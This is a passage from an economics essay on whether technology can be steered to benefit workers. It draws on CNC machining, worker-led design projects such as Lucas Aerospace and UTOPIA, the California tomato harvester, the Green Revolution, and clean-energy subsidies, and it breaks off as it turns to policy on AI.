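To estimate how CNC affected employment, Boustan and colleagues needed to separate its effects from the decisions of American employers. They started with the tools that each of seven American metal industries owned in 1958, before the technology spread. They then tracked how quickly Japanese, German and Italian exports of each type of tool switched to CNC. If 60 percent of exported lathes and 20 percent of exported grinding machines had switched, an industry whose tools were three-quarters lathes and one-quarter grinding machines would have an exposure of 50 percent, and one with the opposite mix would have 30 percent.

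A difference of 10 percentage points, about the gap between aircraft and motor vehicles in 1990, went with the following changes:

| Outcome | Change with 10 points more exposure |
|---|---|
| Output (value added) per worker | about 9 percent higher |
| Production jobs | about 11 percent lower |
| Jobs held by people with a high school education or less | about 14 to 21 percent lower |
| Jobs held by college graduates | about 19 percent higher |
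| Non-union jobs | about 15 percent lower |
| Union jobs | no clear change |

Total employment in the more exposed industries fell by about 6 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The abstract of an earlier version, *Automation After the Assembly Line*, had reported a rise. Some workers moved to other kinds of manufacturing, and more of them went back to college. In the places most exposed to CNC, job growth outside metalworking roughly offset the losses within it.

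Boustan and colleagues' results for production workers and unions hold up in all of their checks. The rise in graduate jobs disappears when they leave out one industry, precision mechanisms. They also found a fall in the labor share, but it disappears when they account for imports or changes in the workforce. Such sensitivity is not surprising with only seven industries. The peer-reviewed version, Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith (2025), keeps the main findings on productivity, production jobs and union protection.

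Boustan and colleagues suspect that unions protected jobs by bargaining over how new machines were used, rather than by slowing their purchase. When General Motors refitted its plant in Linden, New Jersey, with CNC tools in the 1980s, the union accepted the machines and negotiated buyouts and job guarantees. The estimates reflect CNC as American employers used it, so they cannot show whether jobs would have been saved if machinists had done more of the programming.

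### The Lucas Aerospace plan

The machinists at Lynn could only bargain over equipment that GE had already chosen. In Britain, workers at Lucas Aerospace, which made aircraft components and depended heavily on military orders, were facing job cuts at many sites and tried to influence what the company designed and produced. In 1974 a committee of their shop stewards, who were elected workplace union representatives, met the industry minister, Tony Benn, who encouraged them to draw up their own plan. The committee sent union members questionnaires asking what skills and machines they had and what they thought they should be making.

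The stewards' plan, published in 1976, proposed about 150 products, including heat pumps, wind turbines, kidney machines, a vehicle that could run on both roads and rails, and a hybrid engine in which a small motor ran at a steady speed to charge batteries. The stewards also wanted to change how people worked. For example, they proposed remote-controlled equipment that would let miners and firefighters do dangerous work from a safe distance while still using their own skill to guide each movement. The plan was meant to benefit Lucas's workers, who would keep their jobs, and people who needed products that the market neglected.

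Supporters built working prototypes of a heat pump and a road-rail bus with help from university and polytechnic engineers. Lucas rejected the plan and said it would stay with its existing business. The government left the matter to the company and the official unions. National union leaders were wary of the committee, which was outside their structures. In 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, a design engineer and one of the plan's leaders.

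Heat pumps and hybrid cars later became large industries, which suggests that the stewards' technical judgment was good. Lucas might still not have made money from them in 1976, since it would have needed new customers, sales staff and years of development. The stewards could design and even build a product, but they never got far enough to test whether it would be profitable, because Lucas's managers decided what its factories would make.

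### A lathe for skilled machinists

In the early 1980s Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer at the University of Manchester Institute of Science and Technology (UMIST), led a publicly funded project to build a CNC lathe whose operator would not be subordinate to it. Social scientists worked alongside the engineers, and Cooley was one of the project's advisers.

The machinist worked from the drawing, planned the cuts and wrote the program at the lathe. The computer calculated the geometry and handled the repetitive work, and the machinist could change what it proposed. The design therefore kept the main advantage of record-playback, a program made by someone who knew how to cut metal, and added the computed paths that record-playback lacked.

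The team showed that a computer-controlled lathe could work this way. From 1986 the European Community's research program ESPRIT paid for a larger successor with British, Danish and German partners, who extended the idea from one lathe to a whole workshop. It included scheduling software for the shop floor, a drawing system that let designers and machinists exchange sketches, and a production cell whose operators planned their own work. This project also produced prototypes, but the complete system did not become a standard commercial product.

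One reason is that toolmakers were already selling part of the UMIST design. In 1981 the Japanese firm Mazak introduced a control that prompted the operator for dimensions and materials, so a machinist could program a lathe without learning a programming language. A workshop could buy this feature without adopting the rest of UMIST's approach. Larger employers that preferred to program in an office had no reason to pay for a machine designed for programming on the shop floor. UMIST's design made the skilled job possible, but no design could stop an employer from sending finished programs to the lathe and hiring a less skilled person to load it.

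### UTOPIA and the newspaper page

The Norwegian Iron and Metalworkers' Union had tried to settle that question through bargaining. In 1971, Noble reports, it hired the government-run Norwegian Computing Center to study new computer systems. The project produced textbooks for shop stewards and agreements that gave unions a say in new technology. Kongsberg, the first plant to take part, had a "data shop steward" who examined each proposed system and always found features for monitoring workers.

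Unions in Sweden and Denmark supported similar projects, but they were still reacting to systems that other people had designed. In the UTOPIA project, which ran from 1981 to 1985, the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union tried to design a system itself, working with computer scientists and work researchers in Sweden and Denmark, including Pelle Ehn, Susanne Bødker and Morten Kyng. The union's members laid out newspaper pages and prepared pictures. Computers had already eliminated much of the work of setting type in metal, and page layout seemed likely to be next.

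The team treated the computer as a set of tools for a skilled typographer. Workers would see the page on a large screen and move text and pictures with a handheld pointing device, judging the result by eye as they had on paper. Suitable screens were expensive and rare, so the researchers first built mock-ups from plywood, paper and projected slides. Graphic workers acted out their jobs with these and pointed out what was missing, long before anyone had written the software. This let people without programming experience shape the design, and researchers elsewhere adopted the method under the name *participatory design*.

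The Swedish state-owned publisher Liber drew on the project's ideas in developing a newspaper system called TIPS. The Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet tried out the picture-editing part, but the full system never succeeded commercially. Liber was a small supplier with much larger competitors, and it still had a lot of expensive development to do. In 1985 the American company Aldus released PageMaker for the Apple Macintosh, which let anyone with a desktop computer and a mouse arrange a page on the screen.

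PageMaker offered a cruder version of what the graphic workers had wanted, without their training program or their claim to the job. A newspaper could give it to a typographer, a journalist or an editor. Journalists had their own interest in page layout and belonged to a different union from the one that worked with UTOPIA. Even if TIPS had sold well, the software could not have reserved the work for graphic workers. That would have required an agreement with each newspaper, and probably with the journalists too.

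## The tomato harvester and seeds bred for particular places

In the late 1960s, a machine took over most of the work of picking California's canning tomatoes within about five years. Unlike machinists and typographers, the pickers had no union that could bargain over new equipment. Engineers and plant breeders at a public university, the University of California, Davis, had designed the machine. Public research can pursue goals that no company would pay for, which may make it well suited to designing for people whom markets neglect. But someone still has to choose those goals, and researchers do not control what farmers, employers and buyers do with the results.

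### A tomato bred for a machine

People who pick tomatoes by hand can leave the green fruit to ripen and return to a field several times. A harvester cuts the whole plant and shakes the tomatoes loose, so it can harvest each plant only once. The Davis plant breeder Jack Hanna therefore looked for plants whose tomatoes ripened together, came off the vine easily and survived rough handling. Miyao and Hartsough (2010) report in *History of Mechanized Harvesting of Processing Tomatoes in California* that Hanna was already selecting plants for such traits when the engineer Coby Lorenzen and his colleagues joined the effort in 1949.

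*From Ketchup to California Cuisine* (Carlisle-Cummins, 2015) describes more than a decade of failed prototypes. Tomatoes split, the machine broke down when it hit clods of dirt, and other plant scientists laughed at the project. Growers also had little need for a harvester. The Bracero program, a series of agreements between the United States and Mexico that ran from 1942 to 1964, let them hire Mexican workers on seasonal contracts. These braceros made up about 80 percent of the tomato pickers. A company would have found it hard to justify so many years of research to save such cheap labor.

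By 1961 Ernest Blackwelder, a local machinist, was selling a harvester based on the Davis design and recommending Hanna's VF145 tomato to go with it. About 12 workers rode on each early machine to remove green fruit and dirt. According to Choices (2012), a magazine on farm economics, harvesting this way took 2.9 hours of labor per ton, 60 percent less than by hand.

Growers bought few harvesters until the Bracero program ended. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* traces what followed:

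| Year | Harvesters in California | Share of the crop picked by machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 25 | 0.5 percent |
| 1965 | 250 | 20 percent |
| 1966 | 512 | 70 percent |
| 1970 | not given | 99.9 percent |

Between 1965 and 1966 the number of machines doubled, but the share of the crop they picked more than tripled. Growers who had lost their braceros probably ran each machine longer. Canneries changed their equipment to receive machine-picked fruit and stopped paying extra for hand-picked tomatoes. The new tomatoes had less flavor, but this mattered little in ketchup.

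### Fewer growers and fewer pickers

A harvester has to cover a lot of land to pay for itself. If owning one costs $10,000 a year and it saves $50 an acre, a grower needs 200 acres of tomatoes to break even. A grower with 40 acres would lose $8,000 a year unless neighbors shared the machine. Winner, who also discusses the harvester in *The Whale and the Reactor*, writes that California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973. Carlisle-Cummins reports a faster decline, in which 4,428 of 5,000 growers went out of business in five years, but calls this an 82 percent fall when those numbers give 89 percent. The exact figure is uncertain, and some of these growers may have switched to other crops.

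California had large farms long before the tomato harvester. In *Mechanization and Mexican Labor in California Agriculture*, Runsten and LeVeen (1981) show that farms of 1,000 acres or more held about half of the state's cropland in 1900, compared with 1 percent in Iowa. These farms had long depended on hired workers, often immigrants. Runsten and LeVeen argue that growers turned to machines only when they could no longer control the supply of labor.

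The Nation's *The Farm Workers' Next Battle*, written from the workers' side, puts the tomato harvest workforce at 50,000 in 1964 and 18,000 in 1972, and attributes the loss of 32,000 jobs to the harvester. But if 80 percent of the 1964 workers were braceros, only about 10,000 were not, which is fewer than the 18,000 people employed in 1972. Most of the lost jobs had belonged to braceros, whom the government sent home. Without the machine, growers would have had to replace many of them, so the harvester may have kept other workers from getting those jobs.

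By 1976 growers were planting more tomatoes, and the number of harvest workers had risen to 27,000. Then electronic sorters began to replace the people who rode on the machines, cutting each crew from 15 or 20 workers to two to six. *The Nation* predicted that only 3,000 harvest jobs would remain. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* cites the Berkeley economist William Metzler, who found that mechanization shortened farm workers' working year and that many families came to rely on welfare for part of the year.

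More tomatoes also meant more jobs in canneries. For this reason, Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* describes the harvester's overall effect on the farm labor market as unknown. But a new cannery job helped only a picker who could get it, and the totals don't show how many pickers got one.

### How the gains were divided

The harvester halved the cost of harvesting, according to Invention & Technology's *UC-Blackwelder Tomato Harvester*. Growers responded by planting more. California had 130,000 acres of canning tomatoes in 1960 and 270,000 in 1977, though some of this growth would have happened anyway. The economists John Brandt and Ben French simulated the industry with and without the harvester and estimated that it added 30,000 to 85,000 acres and lowered the price growers received by about $7 to $20 a ton, adjusted for inflation. The estimated effects were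 larger when they assumed that hand labor would have become more expensive.

In 1987 Kim, Schaible and colleagues, in *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, used these simulations to divide the gains from 1960 to 1977 among three groups:

| Group | Gain if hand labor had stayed cheap ($ million) | Gain if hand labor had cost twice as much ($ million) |
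|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 297 | 733 |
| Canning companies | 70 | 197 |
| Growers | 70 | 197 |

Consumers received about two-thirds of the total. The canning companies gained because there were few of them and they usually followed the same leader in setting prices. A buyer in this position can pay less than a tomato is worth to it without losing all its suppliers. Kim and colleagues used a supply elasticity of 1.627, meaning that growers supply about 1.6 percent more tomatoes when the price rises by 1 percent. They divided the growers' price by this elasticity to find the companies' margin. In 1977 growers received $32.06 a ton, so the margin was $19.70, and they would have received $51.76 a ton in a competitive market.

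This calculation in effect treats the canning companies as a single buyer, which probably overstates their power. The consumers' share may also be too high, because the method assumes that every business between the cannery and the shopper passed on its savings, and some canners and supermarkets may not have.

The growers' gain is the least certain of the three. Brandt and French estimated it at between a loss of $62 million and a gain of $164 million. They drew the supply curve as a straight line, which implied that growers would deliver some tomatoes even at a price of zero. Kim and colleagues used a curved line to avoid this, and the loss disappeared. The data don't show which curve is right, because nobody has observed how many tomatoes growers would supply at very low prices. The growers' total also combines the large farms that expanded with the small ones that stopped growing tomatoes.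 The table omits farm workers because Kim and colleagues left out the cost to displaced pickers.

Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, compared the gains from the harvester with everything public and private researchers had spent to develop it. The gross return was about 1,000 percent, or roughly $10 for every dollar of research. They then subtracted the wages displaced workers had lost, as if someone had compensated them, and found the net return was still highly favorable.

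Economists call this a compensation test, which goes back to work in 1939 by Hicks and by Kaldor. A change passes if the winners could fully repay the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually repay them. Suppose research costs $1 million, and the resulting machine saves $10 million but costs workers $4 million in wages. The winners could cover the lost wages and the research and still have $5 million left.

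California's tomato pickers received no compensation. Schmitz and Seckler explain that the pickers were unorganized, so nobody demanded it. General Motors workers in Linden had a union, which negotiated buyouts when the company modernized their plant. Paying the pickers would also have been difficult, since many had been seasonal workers from Mexico and nobody identified most of the people who lost out. Schmitz and Seckler called for policies that would share the benefits and costs of new technology more equally.

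### The lawsuit against the university

In 1979 the California Agrarian Action Project, a group that supported small farmers and the rural poor, joined with 19 farm workers to sue the university. They argued that the university's mechanization research served large agricultural businesses and harmed small farmers, workers and consumers. Around the same time, Runsten and LeVeen report, the US secretary of agriculture abruptly cancelled federal funding for research on labor-saving technology in California. The state paid for most of the research, so the loss of federal money alone could not end it.

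The longest-lasting part of the case concerned the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives federal money to state agricultural research stations. In 1987 a trial judge ordered the university to set up a process to check that this money benefited the groups Congress meant to help, with small family farmers first. In the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, the university's representative, Morrison, worried that open-ended interference would turn research into politics.

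The California Court of Appeal reversed the order in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989). Neither the Hatch Act nor its legislative history contains the phrase "small family farmer." The act's purposes include efficient production, rural welfare and benefits to consumers, and it does not rank farmers by size. The Department of Agriculture had approved the university's procedures and reviewed each project that received Hatch money. Congress had also passed a separate law to support research for small farms, which suggested that it had not meant to narrow the Hatch Act.

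The judges did not decide whether the harvester had been good for California. The trial court never found that Hatch money had paid for harmful research, and the Court of Appeal wrote that "the judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy." Even a win for the plaintiffs would have affected only a small part of the university's work, because federal grants of all kinds made up 3 percent of the research station's budget.

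The campaign had more effect outside court. Carlisle-Cummins says the bad publicity pushed the university to create a Small Farm Center in 1979. The Agrarian Action Project also helped write a 1985 state bill that funded a university program on sustainable agriculture. These programs could change what the university studied next, but the tomato harvest had been almost fully mechanical since 1970.

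### What happened when the braceros left

The lawsuit blamed the machine for lost jobs, but growers adopted it just as the government was sending braceros home. Data from California's tomato farms alone cannot separate the effects of the two events, so *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2017) compares states. The government had ended the bracero program to help American farm workers, expecting wages to rise once almost half a million seasonal workers left. Braceros had made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labor in some states and none in others. If the government was right, wages should have risen faster after 1964 where braceros had been most common.

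Clemens and colleagues calculated that, in a state where braceros made up 30 percent of seasonal labor, wages should have risen by about 12 percent if farmers changed nothing, and by about 3 percent if they only bought more of their usual equipment. Farm wages instead rose no faster in these states than elsewhere. The estimate for such a state is a relative fall of about 2.5 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero but significantly below even the predicted 3 percent rise. Employment of domestic seasonal workers did not rise either.

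The researchers found little sign that unauthorized workers took the braceros' places. Over 99.5 percent of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and arrests at the border did not jump in the next few years.

They attribute this to farmers changing their methods. Suppose picking by hand takes one worker for every 2 acres, and picking by machine takes one for every 5. A district with 1,000 acres and 440 workers can pick 800 acres by hand and 200 by machine. If 150 workers leave, the remaining 290 can still harvest all 1,000 acres by picking 300 by hand and 700 by machine. Each method is as productive as before, so growers have no reason to raise wages. This works only if a machine is available and some growers already find it worth using.

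The Davis team had a working tomato harvester by the time the braceros left. Only California and Ohio kept records of its spread, and adoption jumped in California but not in Ohio, which had used almost no braceros. Growers of other crops, including lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, had no such machine. Clemens and colleagues checked six of these crops and found that production fell sharply and stayed low in five. Runsten and LeVeen describe how strawberry growers turned to sharecropping while white asparagus production left California. Hanna and Lorenzen's choice of crop therefore affected which farms could stay in business.

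The lost labor also encouraged new inventions. San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, studied 16 crops whose dependence on foreign workers had ranged from 55 percent of seasonal labor in lettuce to 2 percent in tobacco. A computer program searched the text of American patents for the crops' names and found 2,563 patents on harvesting and mowing from 1948 to 1985. San then compared how the number of patents for each crop changed after 1964.

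Each additional percentage point of foreign labor in a crop's workforce went with 3.3 percent more harvesting patents after the program ended. A crop with a share 10 points higher than another's would have gained about 39 percent more patents. Harvesting patents rose quickly, peaked three or four years after the braceros left, and stayed high for at least 15 years. The effect was strongest for harvesting, which needed the most labor, and San found no clear increase in patents for working the soil. Labor scarcity led to more invention here, as the price effect predicts, whereas the evidence in Hanlon's cotton study fit the market-size effect better.

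San checked in several ways whether the crops that relied on bracero labor were already heading toward mechanization. Patents for these crops had not been growing faster than patents for other crops before 1965, and estimates based on how close each crop grew to the Mexican border gave similar or larger effects. Still, 16 crops are a small sample, and a patent does not always lead to a machine that farmers can use.

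The new inventions did not make up for the lost workers. In states that had used braceros, farmland in the counties most exposed to the change had a lasting fall in relative value. Farm owners therefore lost, and American farm workers, whom the policy was supposed to help, did not clearly gain. San did not measure the benefits to consumers or to companies that sold machines.

### Seeds for other countries' pests

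A harvester built for California can work in Ohio if Ohio's growers plant the right tomato. Seeds are harder to move because a variety that resists one region's pests may have no defense against another's. The western corn rootworm is a major problem for maize farmers in the United States, while the maize stalk borer attacks crops in Africa. Seed companies have reason to work on the rootworm, since American farmers can pay more for protection. Harvard's *Who Benefits from Technological Progress* estimates that about half of the world's private spending on agricultural research is in the United States.

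Moscona and Sastry (2025), in *Inappropriate Technology*, measure how much this matters. Their starting point is a record of which pests and diseases attack each crop in each country. For any crop and any two countries, they compare the two lists:

*mismatch = 1 − shared pests / √(pests in country A × pests in country B)*

If 80 maize pests live in country A, 45 live in country B and 30 live in both, the mismatch is 1 − 30/60, or 0.5, where 60 is the geometric mean of 80 and 45. Two countries with identical pests have a mismatch of 0, and two with no pests in common have a mismatch of 1. In Acemoglu and Zilibotti's model, technology from rich countries also fits poorly elsewhere, but the reason is workers' skills, which change with education and income. Pests give a more precise test because a country can have a good match in one crop and a bad one in another, while bad roads or a weak government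 would hold back both crops.

Moscona and Sastry use data on patents, new plant varieties and farm output to follow the effects. Research concentrates on the pests of the countries that lead in agricultural technology. Where a crop's pests differ more from those in the leading countries, fewer new varieties arrive and farmers produce less. Combining these estimates with an economic model, they conclude that poorly fitting technology explains 15 to 20 percent of the differences in agricultural productivity between countries. That is a lot for a single cause, but it leaves at least 80 percent to other things, such as irrigation, fertilizer, machinery and education. The mismatch also depends on who does the research, so it would change if other countries became leaders. (AI models can likewise fit poorly outside the countries that built them.)

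### The Green Revolution

Researchers working for the public benefit had already tried to correct this bias. From the 1940s the Rockefeller Foundation paid for wheat breeding in Mexico, where the American plant scientist Norman Borlaug developed short, disease-resistant varieties. In 1960 the Rockefeller and Ford foundations and the Philippine government set up the International Rice Research Institute, which released IR8, a short rice variety, in 1966. Traditional rice and wheat plants grow tall and tend to fall over when fertilizer makes their heads heavy. The short plants stayed upright, so farmers could use more fertilizer and harvest more grain. Many new rice varieties also matured faster, which let farmers with enough water grow two crops a year. The spread of these seeds became known as the Green Revolution.

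Douglas Gollin, Casper Worm Hansen and Asger Mose Wingender estimate in *Two Blades of Grass* (2021) that the new varieties raised food crop yields in developing countries by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. They calculate that a ten-year delay in introducing them would have left average income in those countries 17 percent lower in 2010.

Consumers received much of this gain through cheaper food. Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in *Assessing the Impact of the Green Revolution* (2003) that crop prices in 2000 would have been 35 to 66 percent higher without the new varieties. Cheaper grain helps poor households most in proportion to their income. When the price falls by a fifth, a family that spends 30 percent of its income on grain saves 6 percent of its income, while one that spends 5 percent saves 1 percent.

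Farmers gained only if their costs fell by more than the price did. Suppose rice sells for $120 a ton and costs $100 to grow. New seeds lower the cost to $60 on irrigated land, and the extra rice pushes the price down to $90. A farmer with irrigation now earns $30 a ton instead of $20. A farmer on dry land, where the new seeds do badly, still spends $100 a ton and now loses $10. The seeds leave that farmer worse off as a grower, though the lower price helps when buying food.

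Many African farmers were in this second position. Evenson and Gollin report that breeders first tried to bring Asian and Latin American varieties to Africa, but these often did not suit local conditions. Varieties bred for African conditions came later, mostly from the 1980s. Meanwhile, African farmers faced lower world prices without the lower costs. Research for poor countries could therefore produce the same mismatch as research for rich ones, because poor countries also differ from one another.

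Within Asia, water mattered more than farm size. *Modern Rice Technology and Income Distribution in Asia* (1994), edited by Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka, brought together studies from seven countries. Where water was reliable, small farmers and tenants generally adopted the new rice as readily as large landowners. Regions without reliable water fell behind. Some of their workers moved to irrigated regions, where growing more rice took more labor, and this migration kept wages in the two kinds of region closer together. Because land cannot move, much of the lasting gain went to owners of irrigated fields.

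Researchers disagreed for decades about whether the new seeds made rural incomes more unequal. In the early 1970s, Thiesenhusen, in *Social Problems of the Introduction of New Technology in Latin American Agriculture*, expected that the seeds, along with machinery and fertilizer, would increase inequality unless governments acted. Donald Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, reviewed more than 300 studies and found that about 80 percent of those that reached a conclusion reported rising inequality. The results depended partly on method, and studies that followed particular places were less likely to report rising inequality than broad essays. In one of the more detailed village studies, Peter Hazell and C. Ramasamy (1991) found that small farmers and landless laborers in southern India gained at least as much in proportion to their income as large farmers.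 Both kinds of evidence have limits, because counting studies gives a weak essay the same weight as a careful survey, and a survey of one well-irrigated district does not show what happened in dry regions.

The rice breeders and the Davis team each chose a crop and the conditions it had to suit, and in both cases cheaper food spread the gains well beyond farms. The harvester reduced the labor needed per ton of tomatoes, while the new rice increased the labor needed per hectare. But the breeders could not preserve those extra jobs, because landowners could buy tractors and threshers to do much of the work. Some governments, such as that of the Philippines, gave landowners cheap credit to buy tractors.

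## Clean cars and solar panels: a direction changed by policy

Foundations and governments paid plant breeders to work on crops for poor countries. Carmakers and solar panel makers fund much of their own research, so a government that wants different inventions from them has to change how profitable those inventions are. People who want to steer technology often cite clean energy as proof that it can be done. The governments involved mainly wanted less pollution and did not plan how the gains would be split.

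### Fuel prices and car patents

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, studied how fuel prices affect invention in the car industry. They called a patent clean if it covered electric, hybrid or hydrogen vehicles, and dirty if it covered the internal combustion engine. To leave out trivial inventions, they counted only those patented in all three of the United States, Europe and Japan. They found 6,419 clean and 18,652 dirty patents from 1978 to 2005. Inventors filed about one clean patent for every ten dirty ones in the 1980s, and six for every ten by 2005.

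Many things could have caused that rise, so the researchers needed fuel prices that differed between companies. They assumed a company patents where it expects to sell. For a company with 20 patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, the American fuel price counted for two-thirds of the price it faced and the German price for one-third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. They set these weights using patents from 1965 to 1985 and followed 3,412 companies and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005. Oil costs much the same everywhere, so most of the differences in fuel prices between countries came from taxes.

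When a company faced a 10 percent higher fuel price, it filed about 10 percent more clean patents and about 6 percent fewer dirty ones. Growing concern about the climate, which could have raised both fuel taxes and clean invention, doesn't seem to explain this. It would probably have raised electricity prices too, but higher electricity prices went with fewer clean patents. Dirty patents for engines that use less fuel showed no clear response to fuel prices, while other engine patents fell by about 8 percent.

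The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Using fuel taxes alone, Aghion and colleagues found that clean patents rose 4 percent and dirty ones fell about 2 percent. One alternative statistical method showed no clear effect on clean patents. When they used only data from 1991 onward, the fall in dirty patents shrank to about 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Public research subsidies had no measurable effect on clean patents and raised only patents for fuel-saving engines, which received most of the money.

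### Why a temporary push can last

Suppose a carmaker has 100 engine patents and 25 battery patents. A new project earns $1 million plus $10,000 for each earlier patent in the same field, because engineers can build on what they know. An engine project therefore earns $2 million and a battery project $1.25 million, so the company puts all 20 of its yearly projects into engines. Each project produces one patent.

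A subsidy of $700,000 per battery project changes nothing, because engines still earn more. With a subsidy of $800,000, the company switches to batteries. After four years it has 105 battery patents, and a battery project earns $2.05 million without the subsidy. The government can then stop paying, and the company will stay with batteries. If the government stopped after three years, the company would go back to engines.

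Aghion and colleagues found a weaker form of this path dependence. A company with 10 percent more past clean patents filed about 3 percent more new ones. If other inventors in the countries where it did its research also had 10 percent more, it filed another 2.7 percent. So a 10 percent increase in everyone's clean patents leads to about 6 percent more new ones. Aghion and colleagues assume that old patents lose 20 percent of their value each year. On these figures alone, half the effect of a temporary push would be gone after about eight years. The effect would last longer only if clean technology became good enough in the meantime to compete without help.

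Aghion and colleagues also simulated when the stock of clean patents would catch up with the dirty stock. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, this would happen only well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent increase in fuel prices would bring it forward to 2020. The same increase did much less when they kept past patents from influencing new ones. Past research therefore makes a weak policy less effective and a strong one more effective, and they recommend strong early action that governments could later relax.

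More clean patents do not guarantee less pollution. Bolton, Kacperczyk and Wiedemann (2023) found that, among companies worldwide, green patents did not predict lower emissions one, three or five years later, either at the companies that filed them or elsewhere in their industries. Car buyers may also use better technology to get more power instead of saving fuel. Between 1980 and 2004, the fuel efficiency of American passenger cars rose by only 6.5 percent while their horsepower rose by 80 percent. Higher fuel taxes discourage this, because drivers pay the tax on every gallon they burn.

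### Subsidies for solar buyers

Solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in 1975 and about $0.25 in 2025, in 2024 dollars (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2026, *Ray of Hope?*). Much of the fall came after Germany and other countries began to subsidize buyers. Germany used a *feed-in tariff*, a price for solar electricity that the government fixes when the owner installs the panels. If the tariff is 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and other power stations receive 5 cents, a roof that produces 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year earns $1,200 instead of $200. After Germany cut its tariff in 2012, panel sales there fell even though panels were getting cheaper.

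Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, estimated how much the subsidies contributed, using data from 2010 to 2015 on 15 manufacturers that made about 70 percent of conventional panels. He measured innovation by efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity. A more efficient panel needs less material per watt, so it costs less to make. Gerarden estimated how buyers respond to prices and subsidies and how much a manufacturer has to spend to improve its panels' efficiency, about $109 million each time. He then calculated what would have happened without subsidies anywhere in the world.

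Without the subsidies, buyers would have installed 51 percent less solar capacity even if panels had improved just as fast. But companies with fewer customers would have had less reason to improve their panels. When Gerarden allowed for this, the figure rose to 78 percent, and panel prices fell only about a third as much as they really did. The larger figure depends on an assumption he calls "somewhat speculative." Gains in efficiency explain only 3 to 32 percent of the fall in production costs, and Gerarden assumes that subsidies caused the same proportion of the other savings as of the efficiency gains.

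His estimates of who would have lost without subsidies show how much depends on it:

| Loss without subsidies, 2010–2029 ($ billion) | Same innovation | Less progress on efficiency | Less progress on all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel buyers | 25 | 26 | 69 |
| Panel makers' profits | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Value of avoided climate damage | 13 | 13 | 24 |

Buyers gained far more than manufacturers in every version. The table leaves out the cost of the subsidies. Taxpayers and electricity customers paid that cost, so some of the buyers' gain is a transfer from them.

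### Panel makers, roof owners and buyers abroad

German customers helped pay for an industry that grew mostly in China. Chinese companies made about two-thirds of the world's panels between 2010 and 2015. IGCC's *How Solar Developed from the Bottom Up in China* explains that they began as exporters with support from local governments. After the 2009 financial crisis, many European governments withdrew their subsidies, and China's central government created a domestic market to save its manufacturers. In 2011 it introduced a feed-in tariff worth 15 to 18 US cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Resources' *China's Solar Feed-in Tariffs*.

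Banares-Sanchez and colleagues attribute 40 to 50 percent of the overall changes in solar innovation, prices and revenues to local subsidies in China. They estimate that the subsidies' benefits to Chinese citizens exceeded their cost by 65 percent, before counting environmental benefits. Cheap factories and subsidized buyers each made the other more valuable, so this finding is consistent with Gerarden's, but the two estimates cannot be added together.

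ITIF's *The Impact of China's Production Surge on Innovation* (2020) describes the demise of panel making outside China and argues that low prices also undermined promising alternatives to the standard panel. Because of path dependence, a policy that helps one clean technology can hold back another. The United States tried to protect its manufacturers with tariffs on imported panels. *Strategic Avoidance and the Welfare Impacts of U.S. Solar Panel Tariffs* (Gerarden, Bollinger and colleagues, 2026) found that the tariffs brought manufacturers modest gains and consumers larger losses. They also reduced jobs and wages in the American solar industry as a whole, probably because many more people install panels than make them.

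Within Germany, electricity customers paid for the tariffs through a surcharge on their bills until 2022. The surcharge covered all renewable power and was about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in the mid-2010s. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year paid about €210, or about 1 percent of a €20,000 income but 0.2 percent of a €100,000 income. To receive the tariff, a household needed a roof and money to invest, and about half of German households rent. Peter Grösche and Carsten Schröder's *On the Redistributive Effects of Germany's Feed-in Tariff* (2014) compared what households paid and received, and concluded that the system was mildly regressive, meaning it slightly favored better-off households.

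Many of the benefits went abroad. Gerarden estimates that 86 percent of the extra solar capacity from German-induced innovation was installed outside Germany. Much of this was in other rich countries or in China, but cheap panels eventually reached poorer buyers too. A 100-watt panel that would have cost $10,000 in 1975 cost about $25 in 2025, roughly the price of a treadle pump and its well. The energy research group Ember reports that Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024. Many went to households and businesses that wanted to escape expensive, unreliable grid power. Families still need wiring and perhaps a battery, and those who cannot afford them stay on a grid with fewer customers to share its fixed costs.

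### Emissions and wages as targets

Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to redirect digital technology as they redirected energy. *It's time to rechart the course of technology* attributes the change in energy to public pressure, regulation and incentives. In a newspaper article, they also call for research money and a promise to buy the results, to encourage tools that complement workers (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2023).

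Gans objects that economists knew what was wrong with fossil fuels, namely that polluters did not pay for the damage they caused. He does not think anyone has clearly identified what the market for AI gets wrong. *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that favors free markets, takes the same view. A partial answer is that some workers earn rents, meaning wages above what they could earn in other jobs. These rents give firms a reason to buy machines that cost the economy more than the labor they save. A government could in principle tax such machines, but it would first have to know what the workers could earn elsewhere.

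Pollution is much easier to tax. A liter of gasoline releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide in any car, so a government can tax the fuel without knowing which kind of car will succeed. Germany chose a technology when it subsidized solar power, but it paid only for metered electricity. It could also see panel prices and sales within months and adjust the subsidy.

No meter records whether an AI tool has helped workers. That depends on demand for what they produce and on how their employer uses the tool. EIG's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, lists what officials would have to predict:

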